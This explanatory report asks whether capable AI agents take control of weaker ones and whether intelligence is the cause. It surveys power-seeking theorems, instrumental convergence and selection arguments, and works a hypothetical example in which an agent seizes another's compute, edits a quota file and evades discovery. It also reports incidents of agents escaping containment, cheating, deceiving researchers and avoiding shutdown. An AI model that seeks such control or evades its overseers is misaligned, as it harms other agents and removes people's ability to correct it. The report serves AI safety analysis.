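# Do more capable AI agents take control of weaker ones, and is intelligence the cause?

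## What the question asks

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI programs that pursue goals, exchange messages and often share resources such as computing time. The programs in a group can differ widely in capability, and AI researchers disagree about whether the stronger ones will come to control the weaker ones, and people as well. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds that AI systems will develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with him, says people desire to dominate because they are social animals, not because they are intelligent, as quoted in ThePrint. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three winners who is not deeply concerned about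 AI's risks.

Suppose a company assigns five agents to its software backlog, one running on a strong model and four on weak, cheap ones. At first they share a fixed daily budget of computing time equally. Two months later, the strong agent decides each morning how much the others get.

The strong agent may have taken control. Perhaps its credentials let it edit the quota file, and it did so again whenever an engineer restored the old shares. Or the company may have given it control because the engineer got tired of settling requests and told the agent to settle them instead. The strong agent may also merely be better at the work. In that case, the weak agents ask it to suggest a split because its suggestions get more tickets closed, and any of them could ignore the suggestion tomorrow.

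Fairly ordinary records would settle whether a strong agent controls a weak one. They would show who changed the permissions and on whose instruction, what happens when the engineer takes the job back, and what happens when the strong agent proposes a split that would leave the weak agent unable to finish its own task. If the weak agent keeps its share, the strong agent has influence over it but no control.

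AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* draws a similar distinction for society as a whole. In this argument, people will give decisions to AI systems because the systems are more competent, and the systems will also make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because good decision-makers can manipulate situations. Both can happen in the same case. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents elected a manager, so the winner's control was given by the other agents, at least at first, but when all the agents came from one model family, the first winner stayed in power indefinitely.

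"Better at the work" is also ambiguous, because dividing a budget is a separate skill. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave language models contests of six problems with one shared reasoning budget, and models failed on problems they had already solved in isolation. The measure of this shortfall differed by up to 60.6 percentage points between models that scored within two points of each other on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks. Each model was dividing only its own effort, but the distinction also applies to the five agents, since the best programmer among them may not be the best at dividing the budget.

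### Agents, ability and power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, messages or a simulated world. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the system also has beliefs about the world and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. The looser definition can be applied without establishing what a given system believes.

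Many agents start from a large language model. Developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, adjusting its parameters step by step in the direction that reduces its errors (gradient descent). They then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Software around the model gives it a user's objective, carries out the plan it produces and reports back what happened. Developers train other agents by reinforcement learning, which does not require human text. The agent acts in a game or simulation and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. It often plays against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models.

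Ability is how well an agent performs across tasks, and an ability gap is a difference in ability between agents in the same setting. "Intelligence" needs to mean something like ability if experiments are to answer the question. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and concedes that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Such a definition makes holding power part of being intelligent, so no experiment could show that intelligent agents lack power.

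Measuring ability by tasks avoids the circularity, but an agent may be superb at one task, such as coding, and poor at another, such as persuasion. Patel argues that power in the real world comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding makes them smarter in a way only loosely correlated with power. So a wide gap between two agents on coding benchmarks may correspond to a narrow gap, or none, in whatever skills win control.

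Power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including through its resources and access. Tarsney makes this precise with decision trees. At any point in a tree, each strategy open to the agent yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes. If point A offers every lottery that point B does, plus others, the agent can do at least as well from A whatever its goals. Often, though, each point offers lotteries that the other lacks. Which point gives more power may then depend on the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power useful for most goals can rank every pair of options.

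### Control and its neighbours

Lazar (2024) calls this "power to" in *Automatic Authorities*. "Power over" is a relation between two parties. At a minimum, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things that he would not otherwise do, a formula that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl. If Alice wants the corporate secrets of Bob's firm, she can threaten to have his arm broken, hack his computer so that his emails reach her, or show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Lazar counts all three as exercises of power.

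Control over an agent is a narrower notion. It is the ability to decide what another agent does or has, even against that agent's own aims. The hacking counts as control, and so does Alice's threat if Bob can't accept the consequences of resisting it. Her evidence doesn't count as long as Bob remains free to find it unconvincing.

An agent can have control without using it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets Dahl's formula beside two other ideas. One is the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which a person is unfree if someone else merely has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. The other is agenda control, described by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which one party excludes options before anyone chooses. A budget agent that has granted every request so far may therefore still control the other agents, because it could refuse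 the next request or because it wrote the list of things they can request.

Lazar adds that a system may be only a tool of the people who deploy it if it merely carries out pre-programmed rules or stays under their effective control. If the engineer can overrule the strong agent at any time and it does not resist, the engineer has final authority and the agent allocates with delegated authority.

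Two agents can control each other, as when each can cut off the other's access to something it needs, but dominance runs only one way. It is a stable relation in which one party regularly yields to another because of force, threat or learned deference. Biologists have settled on a similar definition. *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of research on animal hierarchies, reports one based on the lopsided outcomes of fights, threats and retreats (agonistic interactions). For people, *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) quotes a similarly one-sided test from the economist Samuel Bowles, under which A has power over B if A can use sanctions, or the threat of them, to move B's actions in A's interest and B cannot do the same to A.

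Psychologists also use "dominance" for a personality trait. *Subclinical Primary Psychopathy, but Not Physical Formidability or Attractiveness, Predicts Conversational Dominance* distinguishes the individual who consistently wins one-on-one contests from the person who is assertive, forceful and self-confident by temperament. A dominance drive, meaning a motive to rank above others for its own sake, is narrower still. Having this drive doesn't guarantee winning any contests, and an agent can win all of them without it, for instance because it blocks the others' access whenever it would otherwise miss a deadline.

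Prestige is influence that others grant freely because they value someone's skill or knowledge. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) introduced the contrast with dominance, which is influence gained through force or the threat of it.

Three awkward cases test these distinctions.

A manager may be worse than the staff at everything the team does and still decide what they work on, because the company's rules give the post that right. This is assigned authority, meaning power over others that the rules of a setting give to one agent regardless of its ability. In AI teams, the more capable agent often holds this authority for practical reasons. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a three-agent team in which a model with 7 billion parameters acted as the top-level verifier above two models with 3 billion each. The team did almost as well as one using only the larger model, at 41.8%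 lower cost. The more capable agent in such a team is in charge because a designer put it there. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) separates authority from ability by assigning models to roles at random, then running the same assignment once with a manager who can send work back and once without.

**A market leader with no authority.** Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion in 2012. Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* uses Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom as its example of bargaining power, since he had a great deal of money and hardly anyone to command. An agent that earns most of the credits in a market for computing time also has a lot of bargaining power, but the other agents can turn down its offers. If it comes to own nearly all the computing time, and the others cannot run without buying from it, any agent that refuses must shut down.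 The leader then has control, because it can decide what the others have even when this goes against their aims, although no rule has changed and nobody has made a threat.

**Agents may freely follow an expert.** In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let 100 language-model agents form links with one another while solving problems. Stronger models often became central to the network, but prompts that assigned roles could make weaker models central instead. This centrality is closer to prestige than to control, because the receiving agent decides how much weight to give a link. Prestige also does not have to follow skill. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to task-specific knowledge. Prestige becomes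 harder to distinguish from control when followers can no longer judge the advice or manage without it, and harder still when an adviser shapes what they want. The political theorist Steven Lukes counted shaping what people want as power too, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* says this kind of power is marked by the subject reporting no grievance.

### A factual claim and a causal claim

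The factual claim is that when agents differ in ability, the more capable ones gain control over time. Lazar's ways of measuring power help specify what this means: a more capable agent becomes able to do more to another agent, influence more of its choices, or have the same power over more agents.

The causal claim is that more capable agents take control of weaker ones because they are more capable. If so, raising one agent's ability should increase its control over the other agents, even when its role, goals and resources stay the same and the other agents don't change.

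More capable agents can end up in control without intelligence being the cause, and intelligence can help agents gain control even where weaker ones hold it. In the first case, designers might always put the strongest model in charge. Swapping the models might then show that control comes from the position, though ability would still matter indirectly, as the designers' reason for choosing that model. In the second case, the rules put weaker models in charge, and the effect of ability is too weak to overcome them. Who ends up in control is therefore weak evidence about causes unless a study has varied ability and position separately.

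The causal claim also mixes means with motive. Intelligence might help an agent get control that it wants for some unrelated reason, or it might make the agent want control. Hinton, quoted in *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), expects smarter systems to have both more complex intentions and more ability to escape control. LeCun objects to the claim about motive. He could accept that a smarter agent would be better at seizing control and still deny that intelligence makes it want to.

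### Four candidate causes

An agent may reason that taking control would help it achieve another goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals share instrumental goals such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an agent that cares only about closed tickets could work out that it would close more of them if it set the quotas. A better planner is more likely to see this and to succeed in gaining control of the quotas.

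Selection is the process by which variants that persist or spread more than others become more common, whether or not any person or AI agent intends it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts gradient descent as one selection pressure and the choices of developers and users about which models to keep as another. It argues that aggression or deception could spread among systems that developers select for outperforming their rivals, or that compete for a limited resource.

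*Traits copied from humans.* Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, and can pick up human habits as well as skills. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness and the "fixed-pie error", the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A model might act like a domineering boss because its training text describes many such bosses.

One agent may control another because the rules of the setting give it the right to decide, or because it has been assigned a role that involves deciding. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Campedelli and colleagues in which assigning roles to language-model agents, with no instruction on how to act, could lead to coercion and manipulation. This result shows how causes can overlap, since the role may have worked by triggering a habit the models learned from human text.

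To tell the causes apart, experimenters would have to vary one condition at a time. If each cause acted alone, the expected results would be roughly these:

| Candidate cause | Wider ability gap | Authority moves to the less able agent | Scarcer resources | Less human data in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about means | The abler agent gains control | The abler agent tries to win control back or work around it, if its goal requires this | Control-seeking rises, as the others' shares now cost the agent more | No change, if ability stays the same |
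| Competition and selection | The abler agent gains control only if ability helps its variants to spread | Variants that exploit the post spread, able or not | Control-seeking builds up over many rounds | No change |
| Traits copied from humans | No steady change | The holder of the post acts as people in such posts do | Rivalry rises where people would be rivals | Control-seeking falls |
| Rules or roles | No change | Control moves with the post | No change, unless the rules tie control to resources | No change |

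Scarcity is the least informative condition to vary, because three of the four causes would lead to more conflict when resources run short. Transferring authority to the weaker agent separates the causes better, particularly if the experiment runs long enough for the stronger agent to respond. Varying exposure to human data would be the clearest test of whether agents copy these traits from people, but it is also the hardest to arrange. A language model gets much of its ability from the same text that would supply the traits, so removing that text also changes the ability gap between agents. Reinforcement-learning agents that never see human text avoid this problem, but researchers have so far studied them mostly in games and simulations much simpler than the settings where language-model agents work.

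## The argument that control is useful for almost any goal

Hinton has been predicting for more than three years that AI agents will want control, and his reason has hardly changed. He thinks control is useful for achieving almost any goal. In May 2023, he told a conference that an AI able to create its own subgoals would soon see more control as "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by Digital Watch, he illustrated subgoals with a journey from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport first.

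In the same interview, Hinton said that AI systems would get a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself, saying it would not be an instinct because the systems would figure it out. This bears on whether intelligence is the cause, because if agents come to want control by reasoning, better reasoners should come to want it more often, and nobody has to build in a drive to dominate.

Geoffrey Hinton said in August 2025 that smart agents will very quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 he told the *Atlantic* that an AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In spring 2025 he put the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, but called the figure a "wild guess" (Nolan, *'Godfather of AI' says AI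 is like a cute tiger cub*).

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, understands the world and has some control over what happens there. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for what training produces, not as a claim about consciousness. A larger model trained for longer is better at searching for actions that achieve its goals, so he suggests predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

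Nearly all these forecasts are about people losing control, and few address what a strong AI agent would do to a weak one. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover would presumably extend to other agents, though they are not its target. Hinton even hopes for one kind of control between agents. According to Digital Watch's summary, he called for research to ensure that the most powerful AI systems are benevolent and can control malevolent ones.

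He also asked an interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, how many examples he knew of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one. Kantrowitz answered "zero", according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Even if the weak never control the strong, the strong don't necessarily control the weak. They may trade, or have nothing to do with each other.

### The premises

The argument is older than Hinton's version of it. Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Tarsney reconstructs the steps from there to a catastrophe for humanity. Applied to weaker agents, they come to something like this:

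1. A capable agent chooses actions by how well they serve its final goal, meaning whatever it wants for its own sake.
2. For most final goals, in most situations, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the goal from being changed, and to have more resources, information and options. These are all forms of power or ways of getting it.
3. Intelligence does not determine final goals. A very intelligent agent could want almost anything, so ability alone gives it neither concern for others nor an aversion to power.
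4. Developers cannot be confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed its tendency to seek power.
5. Weaker agents have things the capable agent could use, or can get in its way, and controlling them is the best way to deal with this.
6. So capable agents will tend to take control of weaker ones.

Premise 2 is instrumental convergence, and premise 3 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. People usually skip premise 5. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues from problematic objectives to incentives to seek power over humans. Whether the same incentives would lead an agent to take over a weaker program on another server is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much effort and risk the takeover would involve.

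According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence guarantees neither good goals nor bad ones, though people sometimes read it as a prediction that intelligent machines will be wicked. Someone who accepts premise 3 therefore can't also say that intelligence creates a dominance drive. In this argument, an agent wants control because of its final goal and its circumstances. Intelligence matters because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that control would help it reach that goal.

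Hinton's latest example, in Ma's article, is an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He says a moderately intelligent agent might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. The smarter agent is safer here only if it cares what people wanted, and Hinton thinks current systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have been given. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

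### Counting the goals that favour more options

The phrase "most goals" in premise 2 is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines it precisely and proves a version of the premise. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions affect which state comes next, and each state gives a reward. A goal is an assignment of rewards to states.

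In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches end state A. If it goes right, it reaches a hub, from which it can go to end state B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward in its end state affects its choice.

If the rewards of A, B, C and D are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent goes left only when A is the best, so the hub is the right choice for three quarters of goals. If the hub led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be the right choice for 99% of goals.

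The result does not depend on the particular distribution. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders. In 6 of them A gets the 10 and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting orders in this way. They show that if the options available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, then at least as many orders favour the first choice as favour the second.

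Their measure of power works similarly. The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there on average over many goals, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. The fraction in front converts the total into a per-step figure. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

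Shutdown is like state A because an agent that has been switched off stays off. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that agents following optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

The proof assumes a finite environment and an agent that finds the best policy in it. My example also assumes perfect patience, and the goals come from shuffling, not from a model of how the agent was trained. A more important limit for the question of control is that a Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. Other agents can appear only as parts of the environment that behave according to fixed probabilities. Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they offer this as a conjecture extrapolated from their results.

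Real agents don't find optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if swapping which outcomes it values changes its choices to match. Retargetable decision-makers include any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, even one that chooses badly.

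In the small example, an agent that always picked the end state with the *lowest* reward would also go right three quarters of the time, and so would one that picked at random. The result depends on the number of options behind the hub, not on the agent's intelligence. Ability matters earlier, when the agent has to discover the hub and reach it. So the theorem supports the view that power is widely useful, but it doesn't show that smarter agents want power more.

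### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that some things, such as money, would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also sets out a third, much stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe depends on, which is that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

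Control over a weaker agent falls somewhere between the second claim and the third. An agent might take a neighbour's computing time without wanting to rule the world. Thorstad's point still applies, though. The agent may have other aims that count against taking the computing time, and a proof about one reward at a time shows little about how the agent weighs those aims.

Thorstad also objects to counting end states. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can do harmless things like counting sheep but can never leave. If ten sheep-counting rooms replace A in the example above, the best of the thirteen end states is on the left for 10 goals in 13, or about 77%, and the same reasoning suggests that most agents will go left and count sheep. Either this is an easy fix for dangerous agents or, if it seems absurd because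 no sensible agent would care which room it counted sheep in, the number of end states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

The best reply comes from Tarsney's approach, which ranks two positions only when one offers everything the other does. An agent that stays out of Dreamland can still go in tomorrow, while an agent inside can't come out. As long as the agent loses nothing by waiting, staying out is at least as good whatever it wants, and this holds however many rooms there are. However, this ranking leaves many pairs of positions unsettled. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can get nearly any outcome gives up very little by seeking power, so most of the unsettled comparisons disappear. Two agents dividing a server's daily budget have nowhere near that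 much power.

Thorstad also objects to shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made the first set of values much more likely than the second. Developers likewise don't choose an agent's goals at random.

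Defenders can answer that training fails in ways that are far from random. Thorstad himself describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys as well, and in a setting full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

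GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what agents do when they are working on a task, because a system can explain why an action is wrong and still take it. By September 2026, Bengio could list incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton observed that they had also worked together to deceive the researchers. Breaking out mostly helped the agents with the task at hand, and these incidents don't show them building up power for future use.

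Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to ask how much one can prove while assuming almost nothing about an agent's designers. The results support only a few convergent goals, and power over others is not among them: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. The same argument applies to weaker AI agents, since one that has been stripped of its resources can't later turn out to be a useful partner.

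Leaving less to chance is instead a reason to control a weaker agent, because an independent neighbour can act unpredictably. Gallow's short list therefore gives a strong agent one reason to leave a weak one alone and another to control it.

### How long the task lasts

Gathering power takes time, and a short task may end before that power becomes useful. Someone with a week to organise a party doesn't start a company to fund it, even though more money would help.

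In the fork, the average advantage of going right grows with the number of steps the agent has left. Let rewards again be uniform between 0 and 1, and give the hub a reward of its own. An agent with one step left compares A with the hub, and each is equally likely to be better, so the three states behind the hub make no difference. Turner and colleagues point out the same thing about completely impatient agents. With two steps left, going right gives an average of 0.625 per step, against 0.5 for going left. With ten steps left, going right averages 0.725, close to the limit of 0.75.

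When AI systems mostly answered questions in a chat window, this was a good reason to expect little power-seeking, but it is now much weaker. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) says that AI can do hours of work and no longer always waits for someone to decide what that work should be. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "powerful AI" that would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, with millions of copies running at once.

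Gaining power can be worthwhile even in a task that lasts only hours, as long as the agent can get it quickly enough. A person might spend years building a career to gain influence, but an agent that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file gets in a second what might take a human employee months of office politics. The agents that broke out of their test environments to cheat could use the extra access immediately.

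Taylor (2026) notes in *Misguided power-seeking* that the usual scenarios of AI power-seeking assume rational agents, which try to gain power only when they have a plausible chance of succeeding. Taylor worries that some models might try even without such a chance, because of tendencies acquired in training. The argument that control is useful for almost any goal would not cover those attempts.

### Control compared with trade

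According to Premise 5, a capable agent that wants more power and has time to use it should control the weaker agents around it. Whether this is true depends on the alternatives, which we can work out using the company from the start of the report. The figures are invented.

Each agent has ten hours of computing time a day. The strong agent closes one point's worth of tickets per hour. A weak agent manages only 0.3 points per hour on tickets, though it runs software tests just as fast as the strong one. The strong agent, whose goal counts only its own tickets, has four options for dealing with one weak agent:

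- **Control.** It takes the weak agent's ten hours and runs a second copy of itself, which earns 10 points. Guarding costs 4 points of work a day, since the weak agent keeps trying to get its hours back. There is also a 2% chance each day that the engineer notices and suspends the strong agent for fifteen days. This would cost 150 points, or 3 a day on average. The net gain is 3.
- **Trade.** The weak agent spends eight hours running tests that the strong agent would otherwise have to run itself, which saves 8 points. In return, the strong agent does 3 points' worth of the weak one's tickets. The weak agent accepts, because it would have earned only 2.4 points in those eight hours. Checking the tests costs another point, so the strong agent gains 4.
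- **Avoid.** The strong agent moves its files where the weak one can't touch them, at a cost of 1 point a day.
- **Ignore.** It carries on as before, and the weak agent's mistakes cost it 2 points a day.

The strong agent could take over and would gain from doing so, but it gains slightly more by trading. Small changes are enough to reverse this result.

| Situation | Control | Trade | Avoid | Ignore | Best option |
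|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Trade |
| Guarding costs 2 points instead of 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Control |
| The daily chance of discovery is 1% instead of 2% | 4.5 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Control |
| The tests save 6 points instead of 8 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Control |
| The strong agent works 1.5 times as fast | 6.5 | 4 | −1 | −2 | Control |
| It works 1.5 times as fast, and its goal also counts the weak agent's tickets | 3.5 | 4.6 | −1 | −2 | Trade |
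| It can use neither the weak agent's computing time nor its work | −7 | No deal | −1 | −2 | Avoid |
| As in the row above, but the weak agent's mistakes cost only 0.5 | −7 | No deal | −1 | −0.5 | Ignore |

The fifth row matters most for the causal claim because it changes only the strong agent's ability, not its role or its desire for control. Testing, checking and guarding take away as many points as before, since the agent finishes them sooner but each of its hours is worth more. The ten seized hours now bring in 15 points because the agent can do more with them. A suspension also loses the agent more points than before, 225, but the increase is too small to cancel the gain. A speed improvement of about 15% would be enough to make taking control worthwhile.

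The result depends heavily on the strong agent's goal. In the next row, that agent works for the whole team, so the weak agent's lost tickets count against the seizure and trade is again the better choice. This is a numerical version of Thorstad's bank robber example. An agent that gives substantial weight to others' losses has a reason not to take from them, even when it could do so without being punished.

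Human employers and conquerors have usually had to keep the people they controlled alive and working. An AI agent may not need to, because it can use seized computing time to run another copy of itself. Hinton made a similar point about people in an interview published by Zhao (2025), saying that an AI smarter than us "may not need us at all". In the example, the weak agent is safest when it can do something the strong one would find hard to replace. If a simple script takes over the tests, the weak agent has nothing left to sell, but the strong one still has a reason to take its ten hours of computing time.

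A weak agent is safe being ignored only if it has nothing the strong agent wants. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to whenever the resources would be more useful elsewhere. Indifference to a weak agent's *interests* can therefore lead to the outcome in the first column of the table. The last two rows end peacefully because the strong agent has no use for the weak one's computing time.

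Taking control may also require work at the start. Suppose getting the credentials takes 12 points' worth of work. For the faster agent in the fifth row, control yields 2.5 points a day more than trade, so the agent makes up the 12 points in just under five days, and trade is still better for a three-day job.

The number of weak agents also matters, because one monitoring program can watch several at once. Suppose the original strong agent could guard all four weak agents for 7 points a day. Even if discovery became four times as likely, control would bring in 40 points and cost 19, leaving 21. Four separate deals would bring in 16. But the weak agents can use computing time too, so they have a reason to resist. Bengio observes that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to communicate and collaborate. If the four began to warn and cover for each other, and the cost of guarding them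 rose above 12 points, the strong agent would do better to go back to paying for its tests.

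## The argument that competition favours agents that take control

The strong agent in the ticket example compares four options and picks the one that benefits it most. Competition could put a similar agent in control without any such comparison. Suppose agents differ, for whatever reason, in how much computing time they take from others, and those that take more can run more copies of themselves. After enough rounds of this, most of the agents still running will be ones that take a lot from others, even if none of them wants to rank above the others or plans beyond its next task.

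Hinton has also argued that superintelligent systems will compete with one another, and that the ones that grab the most resources will end up the smartest and win. If he is right, some of the causation runs from power to intelligence, because an agent becomes more intelligent after it gets more computing power. The powerful agents would then also be the intelligent ones, even if their intelligence hadn't helped them gain power.

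Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed this argument at length in 2023. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich trace his reasoning to the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes or life, and Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three. He also argues that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He compares agents instructed not to break the law with agents instructed only not to get caught breaking it. The second kind will generally do better because it has more options, and competitors will copy it.

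His conclusion is mostly about people. He thinks very capable agents would gain little from cooperating with humans, but allows that they might well cooperate with each other. He also notes that an agent can sometimes spread faster by giving resources to its offspring than by hoarding them. So Lewontin's conditions alone don't show that strong agents will control weak ones, because taking control would also have to produce more copies than trading does.

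### Equal ability, unequal growth

Imagine two types of agent that get the same amount done per hour of computing time. One type's computing power grows by 10% a round, perhaps because it asks for more whenever it finishes early, and the other's grows by 5%. The faster-growing type starts with 1% of the total computing power.

Each round multiplies the ratio between the two by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. For the faster type to have half the total, the ratio must climb from 1/99 to 1, and the number of rounds this takes is

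ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8

The faster type therefore reaches a 50% share in about 99 rounds and 99% after another 99. Its share is still only 9% after 50 rounds, so an observer would notice little for a long time.

Ability can't explain this result, because the two types were equally able. If the slower-growing type were twice as good at closing tickets and the growth rates stayed the same, the faster-growing type would still reach half at the same point. Ability matters only if it affects growth. It often will, for instance when a company gives more computing time to agents that get more done, but then the company's rule is also part of the cause.

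Having half the computing power is also different from having control. Both types have been growing, and by round 99 the slower one has about 125 times its initial computing power and nobody has made any decisions for it. If the total supply is fixed, the shares can change in the same way, but the slower type drops from 99 of every 100 hours to 50. Whether it has come under the other's control depends on how the faster type got those hours. The faster type may have outbid it, or may have edited the quota file.

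### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

AI agents vary because developers release different models and users give the same model different instructions. Inheritance is messier than in animals. Users can exactly copy a colleague's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. But Boudry and Friederich point out that developers also borrow from rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, which mixes the lines of descent and makes it harder for a trait to build up by small steps. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that AI agents could also pass on what they have learned during use, which would speed up their evolution.

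Whether some variants spread more than others depends on who copies them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models one possibility, in which 512 users run AI assistants with minimal supervision and less successful users copy the approach of more successful ones.

The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) met all three conditions. Each population had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Agents started with 1,000 units, so one that wrote 300 tokens per answer in the second market went bankrupt in its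 sixth round. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market where mistakes cost money and fell to 10% in the one where words cost money. Late prompts in the second market included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". In a control condition where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording alone does not explain the fall to 10%.

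The second market put a price on words, so answers got shorter. Accuracy also fell, even though the market did not pay for wrong answers, because a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. The agents that spread were worse at the task, which also counts against a simple link between ability and success. In eight of the ten runs of that market, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. This happened without any agent controlling another, since the agents had no way to communicate or trade.

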